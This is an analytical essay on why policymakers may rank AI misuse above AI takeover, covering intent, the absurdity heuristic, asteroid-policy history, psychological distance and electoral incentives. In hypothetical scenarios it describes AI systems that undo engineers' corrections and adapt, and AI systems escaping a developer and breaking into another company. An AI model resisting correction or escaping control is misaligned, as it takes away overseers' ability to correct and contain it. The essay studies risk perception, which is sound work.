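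Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the results are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on either responsibility or loss of control. For language models alone, the results on loss of control were inconclusive.

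A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including one warning that AI might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The result on loss of control was inconclusive even for this group.

Participants answered different questions about loss of control, responsibility and safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. In the group that read the warnings, the new questions could therefore explain some of the apparent change in confidence about testing, and could equally have hidden a change in beliefs about control. The comparison between the two wordings is more reliable because both groups had the same change of questions.

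Words like "think" also don't imply malice. Nobody in the main experiment read about an AI system that wanted to harm people or was trying to stop engineers from correcting it. Hou and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that describing AI with a few human verbs will make an official fear AI takeover, but we can't infer much from them about the effect of a story whose plot depends on an AI system's aims.

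### What intent adds to the two stories

Intent probably makes the misuse story seem worse, but it can't easily explain a large preference for misuse stories. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance of a deliberate epidemic and a 3% chance of an unintended disaster caused by AI, and that either would kill 10 million people. The expected deaths are 200,000 and 300,000, so the unintended disaster should come first. If the official exaggerates the deliberate harm by 79%, as people did with the town's water bill, the epidemic will feel like 358,000 deaths, which puts it only 19% ahead of the unintended disaster.

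If the official gave the unintended disaster a 4% chance, the same exaggeration would not change the order. In one of the original stories several hundred people die, and in the other everyone loses power. An official who fully believed both would have to exaggerate far more than anyone did in Ames and Fiske's experiments to rank the first as worse. Even 79% is a generous estimate, since it comes from 55 people adding up a bill of less than $3,000. An official who strongly prefers the misuse story is more likely to doubt the takeover story than to exaggerate the harm that extremists do.

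The table gives invented average ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much the two original stories might worry officials, and how much versions that change little except the culprit might worry them.

| | Attack on the railway station | Takeover at the research company |
|---|---|---|
| A person intends the harm | 80 (the Harrow Front) | 60 (a resentful engineer plants the unwanted aim) |
| No person intends it | 65 (a misaligned system releases the disease) | 50 (the original story) |

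The two original stories are 30 points apart in worry. Adding a human culprit raises worry by 15 points in one column and 10 in the other, an average of 12.5. Changing the story from the takeover to the station raises it by 20 points in the top row and 15 in the bottom row, an average of 17.5. In this example, the culprit would account for a bit less than half of the 30 points, and the stories' other differences would account for the rest.

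The existing experiments don't settle which cell in the left-hand column should be higher. Ames and Fiske's results suggest that the Harrow Front's attack would seem worse than the same attack by a misaligned system. But people judge machines harshly for physical injuries, and officials would learn much more about AI from a system that attacked a railway station on its own than from one more extremist group. They could easily find the AI system's attack more frightening.

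### When intent is evidence

Officials also have a sensible reason to care about intent, because a person who has attacked once may attack again. Participants in Undeger and colleagues' experiment expected more shocks from the partner who gave them knowingly, and this result held after the correction for doubts about the set-up. They were wrong, since both partners gave the same number, but outside a laboratory it is usually a good guess that someone who harms knowingly will do more harm.

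Suppose an attack does damage *D*, and after each attack there is a probability *p* of another one like it. The expected damage, including the first attack, is:

*D + pD + p²D + ... = D / (1 − p)*

If *p* is 44%, meaning the man had a 44% chance of diverting the river again after each diversion, the total is about 1.79*D*. An official deciding how much to spend on preventing harm could then reasonably treat the deliberate diversion as 79% worse than a one-off accident. The participants who overestimated the bill still made a mistake, because they only had to add up damage that had already happened. But the same tendency could serve an official fairly well in deciding what to prevent next.

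Attackers also adapt. A town that guards nine of its ten similar reservoirs prevents about 90% of accidental contamination, but it may prevent no deliberate contamination, because a poisoner can go to the tenth. It may be better to spend money on finding the poisoner than on more guards, which is one reason police work features so heavily among the remedies for the Harrow Front.

These arguments also apply to some AI systems. The research company's systems undo each correction sooner than the last, so they adapt and keep trying, much as a determined attacker does. An official who takes extremists seriously because they will look for another way in has the same reason to take such a system seriously, provided the official believes it could exist. However, the threat of prison may deter some of the Harrow Front's members, and there is no obvious equivalent for software.

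## Why do accounts of AI takeover strike many officials as absurd?

To accept an account of AI takeover, officials have to believe that software could outwit governments, which has happened only in films. Some may reject the idea because it sounds bizarre, a shortcut known as the absurdity heuristic. Very little experimental evidence supports this explanation, and people who brief legislators report less ridicule than they expected. But the fear of ridicule seems to affect what advocates and officials are willing to say.

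### Judging a claim by how it sounds

The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI takeover. Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) describes it as the opposite of the *representativeness heuristic*, in which people think something is likely because it looks typical. The students who bet on the longer sequence of die rolls made that mistake. Under the absurdity heuristic, people think something is unlikely because it looks untypical, like an egg unscrambling itself or the dead coming back to life. Yudkowsky's examples in 2007 also included machines thinking.

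The shortcut usually works, since very few objects fall upward. Yudkowsky describes three situations in which it becomes a bias:

1. Someone knows the underlying laws well enough to calculate the answer but still goes by appearances. A person who can work out that a helium balloon will rise shouldn't care that rising looks odd.
2. Someone has good abstract evidence, such as a set of studies, and ignores it because the conclusion sounds wrong.
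3. Appearances are a poor guide to the subject. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of the future over periods of about fifty years. In 1913, American prosecutors treated it as evidence of fraud that the radio pioneer Lee de Forest had promised to send the human voice across the Atlantic.

Yudkowsky also claims that people who called predictions absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". A reader of the post rightly objected that this counts only the absurd-sounding predictions that came true. Suppose an official calls ten predictions absurd, gives each a 1% chance, and sees one of them come true. The official gave that result a probability of about 0.9% (0.99⁹ × 0.01). Someone who gave each prediction a 10% chance would have given the result 3.9%, a much better score. But someone who said "I don't know" and gave each one 50% would have given it only 0.1%,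 so the official, though overconfident, still did better than a person with no opinion.

### Do films make takeover harder to believe?

The availability heuristic and the absurdity heuristic imply opposite effects for films such as *The Terminator*. The film should make AI takeover seem more likely if people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, but less likely if they judge it by whether it sounds like real life, because the film puts takeover in the same category as time travel.

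*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft of a book chapter published in 2008, describes two ways fiction can affect how people think about these risks. Reporters who mention *The Terminator* seem to treat it as an earlier case of AI takeover, which Yudkowsky calls generalising from fictional evidence. People also discuss human extinction quite calmly, perhaps because "the end of the world" makes them think of myths and novels, where nobody really dies. Yudkowsky presented this second effect as a personal observation and noted that the psychology of extinction risks had no experimental literature yet.

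Other scholars, such as Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), argue that films reinforce exaggerated worries about AI. *Are the robots taking over?* lists 17 of these films, from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*. If films can explain both why people fear takeover and why they laugh at it, they don't help much in predicting how an official will react.

In an experiment described in Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young asked 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. Neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor first asking people which science-fiction films they had seen made a significant difference to opinions overall. The question about films affected only people who had seen a lot of science fiction, and it made them more opposed to the weapons. The experiment therefore found no sign that people dismiss a danger because it resembles a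 film. But these weapons are much closer to existing technology than AI takeover is, and the respondents were not officials.

A direct test of the absurdity heuristic would give people two claims with equally strong evidence, one of which sounded bizarre. No published study appears to have done this with AI. In the German survey, the public rated the end of humanity as less bad than misuse by criminals. This suggests the heuristic may be at work, but hurried answers could also explain the result.

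Yudkowsky's chapter also warns against using psychology to win arguments, because any uncomfortable idea will seem to match at least one known error. This applies to the absurdity heuristic too, since showing that an official laughed at takeover for a bad reason does not show that takeover is likely.

### When dismissal is reasonable

Officials have to ignore most of what they hear. Suppose a legislator's office receives 200 bizarre warnings a year, and one of them deserves action. Spending ten hours on each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee. Dismissing them all because they sound absurd would take no time and be right 99.5% of the time. LessWrong's *Absurdity heuristic* calls this kind of dismissal a form of "epistemic hygiene", a way to keep out nonsense.

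Being right 99.5% of the time isn't good enough if the other 0.5% is a catastrophe. The office could spend five minutes on each warning, checking who is making it and whether anyone can verify the evidence, and then study only the few that pass. The checks would take about 17 hours a year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and decides that monkeys turning into humans is too absurd to think about. His first reaction is understandable, but he is wrong to stop there when many biologists could show him the evidence. Similarly, an official who has heard about takeover once, from a stranger, has little reason to feel guilty about ignoring it. Ignoring it is harder to defend after leading computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned about it.

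### How much evidence should change an official's mind

Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the dangers of superintelligence, opened a Harvard talk with a story about mad scientists who claim to be breeding highly intelligent "razor crabs" to run factories and weapons. Soares said people might laugh at first but should start to worry if the scientists make progress, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026).

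Bayes' rule shows how much they should worry:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

Suppose an official is judging the claim that AI developers are on course to lose control of their systems. A campaigner's warning is weak evidence because campaigners tend to give warnings whether or not they are right. Say the warning is twice as likely if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false, so it doubles the odds. Now suppose AI systems escape from their developer and break into another company. Say there was an 80% chance of such an event by now if the claim is true and a 4% chance if it is false, so the event multiplies the odds by 20.

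| Starting probability | After the warning | After the warning and the event |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 1% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The official who starts at 1% is right both to be unmoved by the campaigner and to take the possibility of takeover very seriously. A starting point of 1% isn't extreme. Hilliard and colleagues cite estimates for the narrower claim that AI will cause human extinction. *Superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records, put the chance at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%.

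No event can change the estimate of an official in the bottom row, who considers takeover impossible. One of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe in this way. An official in the second-to-last row, who thinks takeover is absurd but puts its probability at 1 in 10,000, will also seem almost immovable despite updating correctly.

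The event also has to be well documented. Companies exaggerate and reporters make mistakes. If this meant there was a 20% chance of hearing such a story even when nothing had escaped, the story would multiply the odds by only about 3.6, and the official who started at 1% would end up at about 7% instead of 29%.

The figure of 20 is also an assumption, and people could reasonably disagree about it. Someone who sees an escape as an ordinary software fault would expect one whether or not developers were losing control, so they would learn very little from it.

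### The cost of sounding strange

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The top Democrat on a House committee told Axios anonymously that people who arrive with extreme predictions like Coxon's usually undermine their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

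This was not the typical public reaction. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action after the warnings, though Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying. The sceptical Democrat also thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, partly so that the lawmaker's own staff wouldn't have to spend time learning about it.

The lawmaker's rule may still be sensible. Suppose 90% of the people who brief an official are reliable, and that reliable people make an extreme prediction in 1% of meetings and unreliable people in 20%. When the official hears an extreme prediction, the chance that the speaker is reliable falls from 90% to 31%.

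But the rule also gives reliable people a reason not to voice their alarming views, which makes extreme predictions a sign of unreliability. If reliable people made such predictions in 5% of meetings instead of 1%, the official could be 69% confident that a speaker who made one was reliable. Each reliable person who stays quiet therefore makes speaking up slightly riskier for the next.

People also look to others to decide whether something is an emergency. Yudkowsky's chapter describes an experiment in which smoke came into a room from under a door. 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did. AI takeover is a much stranger danger than smoke, so officials may rely at least as much on their colleagues' reactions when judging it.

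People who brief officials report mixed reactions. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus, who worked with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus had expected to hear that extinction sounded like science fiction. Most staffers were open-minded, though Orpheus cautions that they are paid to be polite. Some were already worried about AI like Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in *The Terminator*. But staffers had about a hundred other priorities, and many were glad that somebody else was working on the problem.

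Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control only as one item in a list of dangers, and later regretted not emphasising it more. In MIRI's essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes urging guests at a dinner to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry.

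The guests seem to have chosen a misuse story because they thought an official would accept it more easily. Advocates may bring up bioweapons for the same reason. Soares collects such anecdotes to argue for blunter warnings, so they are probably not a fair sample. He also reports that some members of Congress praised the book privately but none had agreed to endorse it in public. They apparently didn't find its argument absurd but may have worried that voters or colleagues would.

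ControlAI's British campaign suggests that this worry can fade. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters of its statement on extinction were the hardest to win, because they saw more risk in taking a public position. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues to the campaign, and the total passed 100. The growing number of signatures probably made signing feel safer, but letters from constituents and news about AI could also have helped.

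Opinions differ on whether advocates should be blunt. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for starting with something other than extinction, based on focus groups in which ordinary people at first found catastrophic risk from AI implausible.

### When people laughed at asteroids

Asteroid impacts, like AI takeover, have no human culprit, and people in Washington used to find them funny. In The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalled a "giggle factor". People would laugh and ask when the last impact had been. His memory may exaggerate the ridicule, but a 1994 book chapter quoted in Cosmic Tusk's *Random Tusks* also names the giggle factor as an obstacle to persuading governments.

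*History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) gives the fullest account. Clark Chapman is an astronomer who took part in many of the events and wanted a larger search for asteroids. In June 1989, his co-author David Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staffers. Columnists made fun of a speech in which Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts.

Congress took the danger seriously anyway. In 1990, a House committee told NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. The committee accepted that a large impact was extremely unlikely but thought it "only prudent" to prepare, since the consequences would be so large. NASA's experts proposed six telescopes, costing $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. In March 1993, NASA sent Congress two brief reports and effectively declined. Chapman partly blames the giggle factor, but also a senior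 NASA official who preferred to spend money on basic science, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan to practise with a bomb on a real asteroid.

In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Before the last piece had struck, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the objects most dangerous to Earth. The report took about a year and proposed a ten-year search for about $60 million. When NASA passed it on in August 1995, the agency advised against starting the search because money was short. By then Republicans had taken control of Congress and an influential staffer had left, and nobody held a hearing on the report.

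The next hearing in NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) is from May 1998. Two months earlier, astronomers had mistakenly announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrawn the warning within a day. At the hearing, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger, and the agency committed to finding 90% of the objects more than a kilometre wide within ten years. Over 600 had been found by the time of a later hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, according to its record. According to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013), by March 2013 NASA had found 95% of the roughly 1,000 objects large enough to destroy civilisation, but only about 10% of those that could destroy a city.

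The comet therefore got officials' attention within days, but the larger search came only after another four years and a false alarm. Experts learned very little from the comet. Chapman writes that estimates of how many asteroids pass near the Earth were already robust by 1990, and that Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as the Earth. An official who knew these figures should have barely changed their estimate of the odds of an impact on Earth. Officials who became concerned only in July 1994 had probably been ignoring good evidence, either because impacts sounded absurd or because they couldn't remember one.

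### Why asteroids were easier to believe in

Astronomers could respond to the laughter with an estimate of the risk. They counted craters on the Moon, dated its surface using rocks that astronauts had brought back, and worked out how often large objects hit. Chapman puts the chance of an impact by an object more than a kilometre wide at about one in a thousand per century. An official who still found this funny could ask any astronomer and get nearly the same answer.

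Nobody can calculate a rate for AI takeover in this way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes loss of control as "weakly plausible". The review rates plausibility instead of probability, partly because most of the research it covers gives no probabilities. The extinction estimates Hilliard and colleagues cite differ by a factor of eight. An official who asks two experts about takeover may therefore get very different answers, and can reasonably give each less weight.

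The first step against asteroids was also cheap and harmless, since it only required telescopes. The next step, developing ways to divert them, was more controversial. Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that this technology was more dangerous than the asteroids. They feared that a madman could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, which added a story of misuse to a natural danger.

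When comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter in 1994, officials could see what a catastrophic impact looks like while Earth was in no danger. An AI takeover would also convince them, but too late for them to do anything about it. They have to judge the danger from much smaller incidents, and experts disagree about how much can be learned from those.

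## Do distance in time and the next election weaken concern about AI takeover?

An official can believe that an AI takeover is possible and still do nothing, because it seems a long way off. The psychological explanation is that takeover feels distant and so stirs little concern, while the political one is that voters don't reward officials for preventing harms that would happen after they leave office. These call for different responses, since a more vivid briefing might make takeover feel closer but wouldn't change what voters reward. The psychological explanation is more popular, but it has done badly in recent tests.

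### Four kinds of distance

*Temporal Construal*, by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman (2003), sets out *construal level theory*, which holds that people picture distant events through a few abstract features and near events in concrete detail. On this view, people think of locking a door next year as "securing the house" and locking it tomorrow as "putting a key in the lock". Their later paper, *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), distinguishes four kinds of distance. An event can be far away in time or space, happen to people unlike oneself, or be hypothetical.

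The research company's story is distant mainly in time and likelihood, because it unfolds over many years and the whole sequence of events has no precedent. The Harrow Front attacks next spring, in the kind of station an official may pass through on the way to work.

Construal level theory says that the more distant an event is, the more people judge it by its general meaning. This can make the event seem better or worse, so the theory doesn't imply that people care less about distant events. In Trope and Liberman's example, "cheating" sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers", so the same act should seem worse from a distance. Similarly, "humanity loses control of its future" sounds worse than "engineers find that last week's correction has stopped working". If the theory is right, distance could make a takeover more alarming.

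The idea that delayed harms count for less comes from separate research on *time discounting*. In many experiments, the value people put on an outcome falls steeply over the first few years of delay and more slowly after that. A common formula is:

*V = A / (1 + kt)*

Here *A* is the value of the outcome if it happened now, *t* is the delay in years and *k* measures impatience. With *k* at 0.25, a harm of 100 counts as 50 if it is four years away, 29 if it is ten and 22 if it is fourteen. Moving a danger from ten years away to four would increase its weight by 75%.

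But Trope and Liberman also report that people discount losses less steeply than gains and large amounts less steeply than small ones. Some people even find a delayed harm worse because they dread it while they wait. Much of this research concerns personal rewards such as money, so it may not apply to policy. If it does, officials should discount outcomes like a takeover least, because the loss would be enormous.

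### The shrinking effect

In the usual test of construal level theory, people read a list of everyday activities and choose an abstract or a concrete description of each. In the original study of time, with 32 participants, those who imagined doing the activities next year chose more abstract descriptions than those who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, so a random person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

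In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions, about 2,900 for each kind of distance. A positive number in the table means that distance made people's choices more abstract, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original effect | New effect |
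|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Living nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move was 95% or 5% likely | No suitable original | 0.03 |
| Social | Someone similar or dissimilar doing the activities | No suitable original | −0.27 |

With an effect of 0.08, the 74% falls to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The effects of space and likelihood were too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions sounded more flattering and people preferred flattering descriptions of someone like themselves. This reversed effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for how flattering the descriptions were.

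Earlier studies were far too small to reliably detect effects of this size. The typical study had 70 participants, while Calderon and colleagues calculate that a two-group experiment would need 4,927 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Small studies that happen to find large effects are easier to publish, so the original results were probably exaggerated.

Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive, some translations were poor and the instructions did too little to make events feel distant. They also report a reanalysis and a new study that both find an effect of time. Removing the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension question hardly changed the estimates, so inattention can't explain much. Participants also rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow, although the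 defenders dispute those ratings.

More careful instructions may strengthen the effect a little. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) had students spend a full minute imagining their lives either one day or one year ahead, and excluded those who got the date wrong. Among the remaining 485, the effect was 0.28, over three times the effect across the 78 laboratories but less than a third of the original. The paper also lists an unpublished study of 897 people in which distance in time made choices slightly more *concrete*.

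The theory's wider predictions have fared no better. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies failed to replicate when repeated with larger samples.

Distance in time probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, at least when they concentrate on the date. There is hardly any evidence that improbability has the same effect. This weakens the theory as an explanation of reactions to AI takeover, because much of takeover's distance comes from seeming hypothetical.

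### Bringing climate change closer

Making a danger feel closer could still increase concern for some other reason. Climate campaigners have assumed for years that it does, so they have tried talking about heatwaves in the reader's own town instead of polar bears on melting ice. Their experience is the best practical test available of that assumption.

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, concluded that making climate change feel closer does not reliably increase climate action. The psychologist Ben Newell, in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), reports that in 27 opinion polls from around the world, most people already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. The reviewers also examined 30 studies and found very little evidence that altering how distant climate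 change feels affects what people do. In some research, the people most willing to support action were those who thought of climate change as harming others far away.

*“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* suggests why. In its two experiments, people who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism when deciding whether to support action, while people who focused on nearby effects relied more on their fear. If this is right, presenting a danger as closer changes what people base their decision on, and someone who feels no fear has no new reason to act. The evidence is thin, though, because the pattern for fear appeared only when participants reported how afraid they were, not when the researchers tried to make some of them more afraid.

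Two large studies give more support to the idea that distance weakens concern. One of them, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 ways of persuading people on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer was the most effective way to strengthen the belief that it threatens society. Strengthening people's sense of connection with future generations, which reduces social distance, increased support for climate policy the most. Both effects were small, at two or three percentage points.

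The other study, *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025), measured behaviour. The researchers worked with an Australian bank that emailed 12,985 customers in wildfire-prone areas about protecting their homes. Of the 6,461 customers whose email named their suburb, 62 clicked a link to learn more, compared with 31 of the 6,524 who got a general message. Naming the suburb doubled the clicks, but that was only about one extra click for every 200 emails. Clicking a link is also much easier than protecting a home, for example by clearing the gutters, and people may simply notice an email that mentions where they live.

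This approach could suit AI takeover better than climate change. Most people already saw climate change as close, so campaigners could do little to make it feel closer, whereas many officials probably do see takeover as remote. But takeover is harder to make feel close, because nobody can say where or in what year it would happen, whereas a climate campaigner can truthfully name a suburb that may burn this summer.

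Some campaigners have responded by talking about other harms from AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on message tests with 1,063 people to argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They also argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. The harms in these messages are both closer and easier to believe in than extinction, so the tests can't show that distance is what matters. Worrying about their jobs also may not make people worry about takeover.

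### Is there a limit to worry?

Advocates who emphasise AI's present harms sometimes complain that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. This complaint assumes that worry is limited, an idea that the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer called a "finite pool of worry" in 1991. If worrying about one danger leaves less worry for others, we would expect a legislator who has just heard about AI takeover to care less about AI fraud.

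*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

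Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the third experiment, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They thought present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. Even the group that had just read about existential threats rated present harms higher.

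On average, participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of present harms and even of AI's benefits. This is odd if they took human extinction literally, though the public in the German survey also rated the end of humanity as less bad than criminal misuse. Because the impact ratings were so similar, the lower concern about extinction seems to come from doubt that it will happen. These results don't show how much of that doubt is due to distance in time.

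The warnings of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points.

The only real hint that the warnings distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where those who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

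Worrying about one AI risk therefore doesn't seem to reduce worry about others, at least over a few minutes. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues that concerns about AI usually reinforce one another. The slight rise in concern about present harms in the first experiment fits this view, but the rise was much weaker in the third. The experiments also didn't compare misuse with takeover, since present harms such as biased decisions and job losses can happen without anyone acting maliciously.

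On this evidence, someone who briefs a legislator on both dangers has little reason to fear that discussing takeover will make misuse seem less alarming. But the two may still compete for staff, money and space in a bill. Officials' time is also more limited than their capacity for worry. A committee that can hold twelve hearings a year and gives three to takeover has nine left for everything else, however worried its members are.

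### What voters reward

Even officials who are very worried about a danger may have little to gain from preventing it. In a 2009 study, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

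By this estimate, a president who spends $10 million on preparedness saves the country about $150 million but gains no votes. The study is observational, and the government spent much less on preparedness than on relief, which would make any effect of preparedness spending on votes harder to detect. Relief also often comes as a payment from an obvious source, whereas a stronger levee benefits everyone nearby and may go unnoticed. Voters may therefore reward relief as much because they notice it as because its benefits come sooner.

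Prevention is hard to see even when it works immediately. Imagine a programme that halves the chance of a major biological attack during a president's term, from 8% to 4%. In 92 out of 100 such terms, there would have been no attack even without the programme. In four, the attack happens despite the programme, and the president gets the blame. In the remaining four, the programme prevents an attack, but the public sees only another term without one. Because successful prevention is hard to see, officials have a weak incentive to prevent either misuse or takeover, so this difficulty can't explain why they would prefer to work on misuse.

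Delay could weaken concern about AI takeover if voters care less about benefits that arrive later. In survey experiments published in 2012, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that people were less supportive of reforms to Social Security, the American public pension system, when the benefits lay further in the future. This was largely because people were less sure the benefits would ever arrive, and plain impatience seemed to matter much less. In later experiments, published in 2017, people were more willing to pay now for future benefits when they had more confidence in the institutions meant to deliver them.

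The distinction matters because governments can reduce distrust. If voters value a benefit of 100 in ten years at only 30 because they are impatient, an official has to offer a larger benefit or a faster one. If they value it at 30 because they think there is a 30% chance of getting it, an official can raise its value to 60 by making the promise twice as credible, for example with a protected fund or an independent auditor. A promise to protect against AI takeover is especially hard to make credible, because voters would have to trust that the danger existed and that the policy reduced it. They could more easily check intermediate steps, such as whether a company had passed an inspection.

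The political and psychological explanations also predict different behaviour from politicians who are about to retire. If elections are the obstacle, legislators who will never face voters again should be more willing to support prevention, whereas retirement should make no difference if takeover merely feels remote. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI. The members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private but would not endorse it publicly fit the political explanation better, since they apparently already took the danger seriously.

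But elections can't be the whole explanation. Most of the people in the national security survey had worked in the executive branch, where few officials run for office, and they still put misuse first. Some may have absorbed the priorities of the elected politicians they served. Gilbert's argument that people react most strongly to immediate threats would apply to them as much as to a senator, but they may simply have thought misuse was more likely to happen soon.

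### What can happen in four years

The effect of a term of office depends on when each harm becomes possible. If a harm has the same probability *p* every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵀ*

If a large attack by people using AI has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one during an official's four-year term is about 8%. If an AI takeover cannot happen for ten years and has a 5% chance in each year after that, it is more likely than the attack over twenty years, at 40% compared with 33%. But the takeover has no chance of happening during the official's current term, or during a second term right after it.

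The table shows what happens as the wait gets shorter. All the numbers are invented.

| | Within one term (4 years) | Within two terms (8 years) | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, possible now | 8% | 15% | 33% |
| Takeover, possible after 10 years | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Takeover, possible after 5 years | 0% | 14% | 54% |
| Takeover, possible after 3 years | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| Takeover, possible after 2 years | 10% | 26% | 60% |
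| Takeover, possible now | 19% | 34% | 64% |

If AI takeover becomes possible in two years rather than ten, the chance of it happening within twenty years is 50% higher. The chance within the current term rises from zero to more than the chance of an attack. An official who cares only about the next four years should therefore ignore takeover if it is at least ten years away, but rank it above an attack if it could happen in two. An official who looks twenty years ahead would rank takeover first in both cases, even without considering how much worse it would be.

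Real forecasts are uncertain about the date. An official might think there is a 25% chance that takeover becomes possible in two years and a 75% chance that it takes ten. The average wait is eight years, which is beyond the current term, but there is still about a 2.4% chance of a takeover within the term (a quarter of 9.75%). An official who plans around the average date will overlook that risk.

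The median forecast in the national security survey was a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would mean about a 15% chance within four years. Most people who give such forecasts probably expect the risk to grow as AI improves, so their forecasts for the first four years would be lower. And an AI system operating outside human control would not necessarily take over.

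Coxon has warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Members of the House of Representatives elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2029, while senators elected on the same day will serve until January 2033. If politicians considered only their current terms, the warning should matter much more to the senators, but the difference is probably smaller in practice because most House members expect to win again and would not want to be in office if it came true.

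## Do officials doubt dangers whose remedies they dislike?

Even a senator who thinks an AI takeover could happen within the current term has a reason to hope it can't, because the usual remedies would restrict a large and popular industry. *Solution aversion* is the tendency to doubt that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Psychologists have found this effect in experiments on climate change and a few other subjects. No published experiment appears to have looked for it with AI, and the senators who object to slowing AI down have mostly disputed the remedy rather than the danger.

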